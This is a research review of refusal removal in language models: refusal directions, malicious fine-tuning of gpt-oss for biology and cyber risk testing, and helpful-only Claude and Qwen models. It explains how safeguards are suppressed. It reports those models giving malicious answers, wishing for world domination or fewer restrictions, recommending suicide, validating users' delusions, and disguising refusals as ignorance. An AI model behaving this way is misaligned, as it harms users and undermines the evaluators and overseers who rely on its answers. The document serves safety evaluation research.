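Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it processes text. At each stage, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in the numbers, and some directions correspond to recognisable behaviour.

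In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the models' activations largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful instructions. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced those refusals, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless instructions. This fits FAR.AI's finding that removing safeguards leaves models' knowledge intact.

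Evaluators have used this finding to suppress leftover refusals, and FAR.AI's training-free removal method also relies on it. That method fell short on the largest Llama and failed completely on the smallest Qwen model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, rather than a single one. It also found regions of the model's activation space in which every direction controls refusal. If refusal has several independent mechanisms, suppressing one may leave others working.

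*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models should or do turn down, using three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, but the wording of the refusals differed, with some citing safety or the law and others claiming confusion or inability.

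When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the other categories. Even their most effective intervention left 13–31% of the original refusals of harmful prompts in place, depending on the model. A residual refusal on a weapons test may therefore read like "I can't determine this from the information given", which a grader could easily mistake for ignorance.

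A model's judgement that a request is harmful is also partly separate from its refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Strengthening a "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction, which makes models refuse, generally left it at no. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

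An altered model may therefore comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. Researchers don't yet know whether this makes its answers vaguer. In a discussion of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether producing refusal words is the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at the shallower level of producing those words. If so, suppressing it could remove the phrases that graders look for but leave some of the model's tendency to withhold help. Evaluators could test for this by checking whether the model scores lower on the questions it internally represents as most harmful.

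Interpretability research also helps explain why multiple-choice tests produce so few refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found that in open questions, the refusal signal builds up gradually as the model processes the text. In multiple-choice questions, the model commits to a letter partway through, and the signal never forms. The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form, adding that instruction to the multiple-choice version reduced the probability of a refusal from about 50% to 5%. The evidence for the internal mechanism is good for Llama but weak for Qwen.

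### What suppressing refusals can damage

Suppressing a direction can affect more than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Suppressing the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues identified lowered every model's score, by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. An alternative designed to have fewer side effects lowered the scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points, so a different intervention can avoid some of the damage.

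The losses can be larger in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four of them, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that the content of the reasoning influences whether the model refuses. Suppressing a refusal direction made all four comply more often, but the method worked less reliably than in models that don't reason first. It also typically reduced their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% of the original score. All four models are fairly small, but most leading models now reason before answering, so the problem is likely to be common.

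A loss of that size can distort the score more than the refusals did. The model in the first example could solve 70 tasks but scored 56 because of refusals. If an intervention eliminates every refusal but reduces the model's ability by 5–30%, the new score will be between 49 and 66.5. A score of 49 is further from the true 70 than the original 56 was.

Evaluators can limit the damage by using the altered model's answers only for the tasks that the original refused. The original solves 56 of the 80 tasks it attempts, and the altered model would solve about 10 to 13 of the 20 it refuses, for a total of 66 to 69 out of 100. Combining the answers this way is also more realistic, since someone misusing the model would have both versions. It doesn't help with tasks where the original gave a vague answer, because the original appears to have answered them.

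To detect a loss of reasoning ability, evaluators need to run both versions of the model on harmless tasks as long and difficult as the dangerous ones. Short trivia questions like FAR.AI's would probably not reveal it. A truthfulness test would also help, because a model that has become more likely to state falsehoods can still write fluently.

### Whether altered models predict unseen attacks

Evaluators can't try every attack, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, investigated whether tests on altered models give a cautious estimate of what untried attacks could achieve. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, kept eight versions from each method, and added one model from another team, for a total of 65.

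They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, measuring success by the score on WMDP's biology questions. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activity.

The original Llama scored 70%. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Prompt attacks raised these scores to 39% at most, while tampering raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it often struggled to write fluently, so its resistance to tampering has little value. Sixteen steps of further training recovered much of the knowledge from every model that had remained useful. Testing these models with prompts alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the knowledge was mostly gone.

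Che and colleagues also compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack on each model. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute used a proprietary prompt attack that they did not share with their co-authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

A tampering test therefore usually, but not always, gives a conservative estimate of what an unseen prompt attack would achieve. The 65 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all of them derive from the same 8-billion-parameter model and many are successive versions from one training run. Including tampering results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

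A bigger limitation for open-weight models is that the unseen attacks in this study worked through prompts, while someone who has the weights can also tamper with the model in ways the evaluators never tried. The study does not show that one tampering attack sets an upper limit on what a better one could do. Testing an altered model therefore errs on the side of caution about prompt attacks, but gives only a lower bound on what tampering could achieve.

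The unlearning experiments also concern suppressed knowledge rather than refusal. Che and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on refusal with nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse robustly and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but with only nine models, they found no clear evidence that success with one type of attack reliably predicts success with the other.

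### Which evaluations report residual refusals

Few published weapons evaluations state how often the altered model still refused. Dombrowski and colleagues come closest, because they give compliance rates for every model after its safeguards were removed. But those rates can't be used to correct the models' knowledge scores, because they come from a separate set of questions.

*FUSE* reports how many answers it scored, so readers can work out how many are missing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions tests on "refusal-suppressed variants" but does not report how often they still refused. This matters even when a developer makes the altered version itself, since some helpful-only versions of Claude still refuse some harmful prompts. An overall refusal rate would not be enough to work out the possible range for each score, because a model might answer every chemistry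 question and refuse a third of those on virology. Readers need the number of refusals on each test.

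## gpt-oss: a developer trains its own model for misuse before release

FAR.AI measured what the Llama and Qwen models could already do once they stopped refusing. A malicious user with enough skill and money could also train a model to be better at dangerous work. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried this in a test it called malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers removed the model's refusals and then made it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

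In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how gpt-oss compares with existing models, how much more capability stronger methods could bring out, and how easily someone could apply those methods after release. They found that the trained model mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level, and that it added little to what other open-weight models already offered. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they state more directly that the net new harm from the release is limited.

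OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the researchers' tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. All the tests used a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. The malicious fine-tuning did not cover AI self-improvement, the third field OpenAI's framework tracks, because the model was far from "High" there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

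### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If that price is roughly right, the attacker lacks expertise more than money.

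This attacker is not the novice that OpenAI's definition of "High" has in mind, which concerns the help a model gives to novices. A novice in biology is unlikely to run a large training project, so the danger would come from a skilled group that trains the model and passes it on, for example by publishing the altered weights. It is cautious to assume such a strong attacker, and Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the training material.

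The assumption leaves out anyone with more resources. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. The start-up might mean no harm, but its model could still be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

### Two stages of training

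The first stage produced a helpful-only model. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second stage aimed to raise capability in one field. For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while working on problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises.

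OpenAI used the same in-house training system that it uses for its reasoning models, so the attempt was probably more competent than most attackers could manage. The researchers hoped to improve particular skills but did not expect a dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive similar training on other subjects. They described the method only in outline and did not publish the altered models.

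### Four biology tests and their human baselines

Gryphon Free Response comes closest to the real danger. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a company that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. The tested model writes long answers to questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and another AI model grades them against a detailed rubric. OpenAI checked these grades against a biosecurity expert's. The expert baseline is about 20%, and the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused.

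The Tacit Knowledge test is multiple choice and covers the same five stages. Its questions are about things that people learn by doing an experiment or by knowing the right colleagues. OpenAI gives two expert baselines. The consensus score, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, is 80%, and the 80th percentile of individual experts is 63%. Every model scored between these two baselines.

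In OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA, the model must say how to fix an error in a published laboratory protocol. The expert baseline is 54%. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, but in the model card OpenAI calls it the consensus score and gives 42% as the median. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because every model scored below 42%.

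OpenAI built the fourth test, TroubleshootingBench, for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 protocols submitted. Twelve other experts answered one question on each protocol. The 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%, and all the models scored below that. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best expert's score, so one or two different participants could have moved it noticeably.

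A model with web access can cheat on questions about published protocols by looking up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that contain answers, and staff reviewed searches that software flagged as suspicious.

All of these are biology tests, although the conclusion that gpt-oss is below "High" covers chemical weapons as well.

### How much came from compliance and how much from skill

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows its results as bar charts. The numbers for each stage come from an online summary of the paper. They fit the researchers' own descriptions except for one o3 score, but they are second-hand, so small differences between them deserve little weight. In the table, each column after "As released" adds one change to the column before it.

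| Test | Expert baseline | As released | Refusals removed | Web browsing added | Biology training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 20% | 0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% (consensus) | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% |

The model's score on Gryphon Free Response rose from 0% to 62.5% as soon as it stopped refusing. That is more than three times the expert baseline and 87% of the score it eventually reached. The knowledge was already in the model, so someone who can remove refusals but has no budget for specialised training would get most of it.

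The other three tests are benign, and the released model rarely or never refused them, so removing refusals barely changed its scores on two of them. On the third, ProtocolQA, the score dropped by four points, or about four questions out of 108. OpenAI had checked that the model never refused on this test, so the drop must come from chance or from slight damage to the model, the problem FAR.AI found when it retrained the smaller Llamas.

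Web browsing helped most with Tacit Knowledge, adding 8.4 points. The specialised biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on the four tests. It helped most on the questions about creating a threat, and added 2.6 and 1.1 points on the two protocol tests. The most heavily trained version scored only 1.7 points higher on ProtocolQA than the model that anyone can download, and 2.7 points higher on TroubleshootingBench, which is less than one and a half of that test's 52 questions.

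Wallace and colleagues reach a similar view, attributing most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Neither requires the expert attacker they had imagined.

### Below o3, mostly

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss falls below "High" relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a less capable model should be too. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing.

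The next table compares the fully trained gpt-oss with o3 and three open-weight models, again using figures from the online summary. SecureBio, an outside assessor engaged by OpenAI, ran the tests in the last four rows. "R1 with browsing" is Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that seems to combine DeepSeek R1 with web search.

| Test | gpt-oss, fully trained | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | R1 with browsing | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
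|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 71.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% | – | 66.6% | 76.8% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.7% | 76.9% | 68.7% | – | 74.6% | 67.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | – | 15.4% | 22.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | – | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36.4% | – | 40.7% | 44.8% | – | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.6% | 49.0% | 44.1% | 50.6% | – | – |
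| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.8% | 47.5% | 43.0% | 44.3% | – | – |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% | 54.8% | 26.7% | 43.1% | – | – |

o3's score on Tacit Knowledge is in doubt, because Wallace and colleagues write that the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, while the summary's figures put it about one point lower. Either way, the two models score about the same on the knowledge tests. o3 is clearly better at finding errors in protocols, leading by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

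o3 has no such lead on SecureBio's question sets. On the three for which the summary gives an o3 score, o3 averages 50.4% and the trained gpt-oss 50.1%, with gpt-oss ahead on two. SecureBio also gave the model long-form design tasks and agentic challenges, and its staff probed it by hand. OpenAI says that gpt-oss came out below o3 in "overall reliability and depth" in this wider assessment. The claim that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 therefore depends mostly on the protocol troubleshooting results and on experts' qualitative judgement.

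### A small step beyond the other open models

Marginal risk depends on how the trained gpt-oss compares with models people could already download. On Gryphon Free Response, it scored within the margin of error of all three comparison models, and on Tacit Knowledge it was about as good as Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a little biological capability but does not significantly advance the frontier.

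The finding that gpt-oss adds little is a fair summary of the four tests together, but it fits the protocol tests less well. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat every open rival by a statistically significant margin, even before any malicious fine-tuning. This matters because OpenAI treats weakness at protocol troubleshooting as the main reason gpt-oss stays below "High". Its scores were still low and only slightly better than its rivals', but the finding that it adds little comes largely from the tests on which all the models already did well.

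The researchers also report that, averaged over SecureBio's tests, the trained versions of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1 with browsing. The summary's figures match this for three of the four tests, with leads of 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points. But gpt-oss was 8.4 points behind on the Virology Capabilities Test, and including that test reduces the average lead to about one point. The researchers may have left it out of the average because it has no o3 score.

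Timing affected this comparison too. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 as the main open-weight model for comparison. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, OpenAI added them and concluded that they had caught up with the trained gpt-oss. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so the evidence for this conclusion comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had been ready to release a few weeks earlier, it would have compared gpt-oss with weaker models, and the same model would have appeared to add more risk.

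### Cybersecurity, where there were no refusals to remove

Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity results, because the original model never refused any of the hacking exercises. Web browsing didn't help either. After the training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

On professional-level hacking exercises, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and more practice at hacking did not fix them. Compliance and web access, which had easily raised scores in biology, did not raise them in cybersecurity.

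### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training material and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Because OpenAI had not yet applied the method to gpt-oss, the reviewers' comments could change the experiment as well as the write-up.

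METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had inflated models' scores, then reran all the models. METR also wanted the training to target the skills that ProtocolQA measures, so OpenAI added material for this. The disappointing score on that test is more convincing because OpenAI had specifically tried to raise it.

METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. One of the five was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did this mainly by showing results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Those results allow the two-stage comparison above, though reporting how often the model still refused on each test would have been more precise.

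The total number of METR's recommendations that OpenAI adopted is less clear. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR's own table lists only eight: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted the partly addressed item as adopted. In the model card, OpenAI gives no separate figure for METR and reports only that it adopted 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

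The two sets of figures must have been counted differently. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But if METR made six of the 12 urgent ones, the others made six urgent recommendations, more than their total. OpenAI may have merged or split some items, or labelled their urgency differently. Under either count, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones. By METR's count, it adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional tests.

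OpenAI limited what reviewers could recommend. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, either improve the elicitation or add a test, and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

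### Thresholds that nobody outside can check

The passage METR removed was about its one unresolved urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria on when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

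This matters because the answer could depend on a single test. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. The trained gpt-oss shows much the same pattern. It scores far above the experts on Gryphon Free Response, above the 63% baseline on Tacit Knowledge, and above the 22% that virologists averaged on the Virology Capabilities Test, but below the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

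gpt-oss is clearly below "High" if that level requires a model to match experts on every test, but it might qualify, as might o3, if matching them on most tests is enough. A reasonable argument for the stricter rule is that a novice whose experiment fails can't continue without help finding the error. But the argument would be stronger if OpenAI had published the rule. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that no other test provided.

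Outsiders also can't tell how close o3 was to OpenAI's "High" threshold. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, the company had treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, so it placed the threshold somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent.

### Whether this was the worst case

OpenAI could have underestimated gpt-oss if its training did not bring out everything the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several reasons this might have happened. Their training dataset was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have improved results by dividing the work among several agents or adding specialised software. More training on basic scientific text might also improve the model's results, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

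OpenAI has answers to some of these points. One inexpensive method, having many copies of the model answer the same question and taking the most common answer, didn't improve its score on the multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge test. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, but o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related data, did no better on biology tests. This suggests that an attacker could not easily gain much by putting the material back. Reviewers also wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part of the study, with small gains, and expected little from extending it.

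According to the online summary, the specialised biology training made almost no difference to gpt-oss's SecureBio scores. Scores fell from 38.2% to 36.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 54.2% to 53.6% on the pathogen test and from 49.6% to 47.9% on World-Class Biology, and rose by 0.3 points on the molecular biology test. The model may already have been near the limit of what it could learn. Alternatively, the training may have improved it on the kinds of question OpenAI had chosen but taught it little biology that carried over to other tests, in which case better training could still produce a more capable model.

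On virology, the version with only its refusals removed scored highest, at 42.2%. Its 5.8-point lead over the fully trained version is about six questions out of 101, which could partly be chance. Someone misusing the model could keep several versions and use whichever works best for each task, so the highest score from any version is a better estimate of the worst case than the last version's score. Using the highest score on each of SecureBio's four tests raises the average from 46.7% to 48.7%.

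"Worst-case" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. A skilled OpenAI team, working under time pressure, found a lower bound on what malicious fine-tuning could achieve. This result is much more informative than a test of the released model, but it may overestimate what a novice could achieve without expert help.

### Why the unequal comparison mostly favours OpenAI's conclusion

Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for misuse, not the three rival open-weight models. They tested the rivals without web browsing except for the Perplexity tool, and got around refusals with special prompts and repeated attempts. They admit that this method underestimates what a determined attacker could do with the rival models.

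The effect on marginal risk can be written out. Suppose the tests underestimate gpt-oss by *g* points and a rival by *r* points. Then

true lead = measured lead + *g* − *r*

If OpenAI brought out more of gpt-oss's ability than of the rival's, gpt-oss's true lead is smaller than its measured lead. OpenAI replies to the objection with this argument. Most differences in treatment favour gpt-oss, so a rival that scores higher despite them is probably more capable.

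This reply holds for Gryphon Free Response, on which R1 and Qwen 3 did at least as well without malicious fine-tuning, but it explains only part of gpt-oss's lead on the protocol tests. The fairest comparison on those tests is between the models as released. Before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored 2.7 points more than R1 on ProtocolQA and 4.6 points more on TroubleshootingBench, compared with 4.4 and 7.3 points after it. The fine-tuning therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the lead.

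If the unequal treatment led the tests to underestimate R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, people already had access to more dangerous models than the scores indicate. That would strengthen OpenAI's case for release, but it would also mean that the absolute risk was higher. The researchers recognise this problem and warn that a series of open releases could gradually bring the field to "High" or beyond, even if none of them is a clear step forward.

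### Harmless questions and closed models

Only one of OpenAI's four tests contained requests that the released model would refuse to a substantial degree. The other three were harmless proxy evaluations. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation. SecureBio supplied four more tests. In its *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that it "remains an open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

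Tests that use harmless questions also miss a possible advantage of open-weight models. A misuser could ask a strong closed model for help with every innocent-looking part of a project and turn to an open one only when the closed model refuses. One reviewer proposed measuring this by giving closed models zero for each refusal and then filling the gaps with an open model's answers. OpenAI declined because its closed models refuse hardly any of the benign questions, so the exercise would show little. OpenAI is right about these tests, but the lack of refusals also means they can't measure what gpt-oss adds when a closed model refuses.

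Comparing gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 has a similar effect. The helpful-only o3 represents what a misuser might get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent pieces. If o3's safeguards work well in practice, misusers could not use its full ability, whereas they can use all of gpt-oss's. A model that scores slightly below o3 could then still add to what misusers can do, though other capable open-weight models limit how much. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company can do little about an open-weight model once it is out.

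There is good evidence that gpt-oss was not a large advance on the open-weight models of August 2025. The evidence that it was below "High" is weaker, because that conclusion depends on a threshold that OpenAI has not published and on a comparison with a reference model whose distance from that threshold is unknown.

### Open models since August 2025

Newer open-weight models have outscored the fully trained gpt-oss on some of these tests without malicious fine-tuning. In Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on virology questions that need no image, whereas no version of gpt-oss in OpenAI's study exceeded 42.2%. SecureBio revised the questions between the two studies, but human experts scored about the same on both versions, so the difficulty is probably similar. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam scored 61%, compared with 53.6% for the fully trained gpt-oss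 and 49.0% for o3.

World-Class Biology is an exception. Beam scored 37.9%, below the trained gpt-oss's 47.9%, but the test has grown from 70 questions to 96, and web access can change the result a lot. R1 scored 26.7% without web access, and the Perplexity tool built on R1 scored 43.1%.

Closed models have also advanced. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 56.2% in molecular biology, nearly nine points more than o3. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology and outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests.

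A developer releasing an open-weight model today can rarely repeat OpenAI's argument that its model must be below "High" because it is weaker than o3. Beam already outscores o3 on questions about dangerous pathogens. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested responding with methods that prevent people from training a model for certain tasks and with investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks.

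## Helpful-only Claude and Qwen models: what else changes when refusals go

OpenAI's conclusions about gpt-oss depend on the assumption, common to nearly all tests of this kind, that a helpful-only model is the original model minus its refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026), a study from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that this assumption often fails. Some of the helpful-only models it examined gave malicious answers to innocent questions, some expressed regret for having complied, and most went along with users' delusions.

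The researchers started with five existing models: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and altered versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Little is public about how most of these models were made, so the researchers couldn't trace a fault to its cause. So they also trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and saw many of the same faults.

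These tests all measure behaviour, not skill with weapons, so they don't show how far each fault would distort a CBRN score. The distortion would differ from fault to fault.

### Malicious answers to innocent questions

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about code. Training a model to answer harmful requests might have a similar effect.

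Khursheed and colleagues asked the helpful-only models eight of Betley's open-ended questions. The altered Qwen3-32B often gave egregious answers. It suggested dangerous or criminal actions, said it wanted world domination, and occasionally cited made-up instructions to ignore human laws. The altered Qwen3.5 was also somewhat misaligned. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely than the altered Qwen3-32B, and in most of them it said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

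OpenAI had seen a narrower version of the problem a year earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a helpful-only GPT-4o on 44 prompts and classified 7% of its answers as misaligned, meaning they showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a benign question about a personal problem. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. The model behaved normally on other subjects.

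Khursheed and colleagues tested whether any further training would have had the same effect by replacing the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, which suggests that the compliance data was the cause. However, this control covered only the training in which a model imitates examples. The full process also included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader approves.

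The kind of compliance data also matters. When the researchers trained one Qwen model on three sets of answers to the same harmful requests, each from a different source, the amount of misalignment differed, though they describe these experiments as cursory. In the post's discussion, a reader who had run similar experiments reported that models trained on answers with an eager or obedient tone became far more misaligned than models trained on plain ones.

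Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave their helpful-only GPT-4o further training on harmless human-written data, and with some datasets its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original 7%. The benign control had a different result, but Khursheed and colleagues began with ordinary models, while OpenAI's model was already misaligned. The extra misaligned answers were mostly of the same few kinds as before. Wang and colleagues don't know whether other models would react this way. If they do, the result matters for two-stage tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the second stage trains a model that has already lost its refusals.

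These changes don't necessarily affect a model's score on a virology quiz. A model that expresses a wish for world domination can still correctly explain why a cell culture failed. The changes could matter more in a trial where people rely on the model's advice for weeks, or in a test of manipulation. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the helpful-only version scored within the range associated with one of its risk thresholds in a test of online influence campaigns. A change in the model's character could plausibly raise or lower that score.

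### Refusals that stayed, and regret

Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts from StrongREJECT and several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some domains.

Part of the reason may be that models can learn to refuse without refusal training. Khursheed and colleagues also trained several open base models, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, on nothing but harmless maths conversations. This taught the models to follow instructions, and some of them then often refused harmful requests.

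The altered Qwen3-32B and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when the user asked about a harmful answer they had just given, and disowned the answer as inappropriate. The researchers' own models did this very often after simple compliance training, and Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the training had not gone very deep. In the discussion, a reader took the regret as a sign that refusal is superficial. One of the researchers replied that the compliance looked like the superficial part, since the models went back to their old values when pressed. Both views can be true if refusing is a shallow habit and the model's sense of right and wrong lies deeper.

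Evidence from inside the models fits this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models, including some whose refusals had weakened so much that they complied with most harmful requests. In every model, a simple probe of the internal activity at the end of the user's request could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Elsewhere in the models' processing, the distinction faded as compliance rose (correlation −0.87). These models lost their refusals as a side effect of harmless fine-tuning, so helpful-only models may differ in detail.

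Khursheed and colleagues also probed their Qwen models for hidden signs of distress. Internal patterns associated with guilt and desperation were stronger during harmful answers than harmless ones, but were generally weaker than patterns for positive emotions such as calm. As far as such probes can measure, the models' inner states roughly matched the even tone of their answers.

If a model disowns its answer afterwards, the result of a single-question test doesn't change, because the model has already answered. In a long task, a model that disowns its previous step when the user asks about it could abandon the project halfway, and a project with hundreds of messages has many points where this could happen. Nobody has measured how often it happens in an agentic weapons test. An evaluator who checks for leftover refusals with one-turn prompts would miss it.

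### Deluded users and ignored instructions

Four of the five existing models supported and validated users who expressed delusions; the exception was helpful-only Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that a model trained never to refuse a request may also learn not to question an absurd statement.

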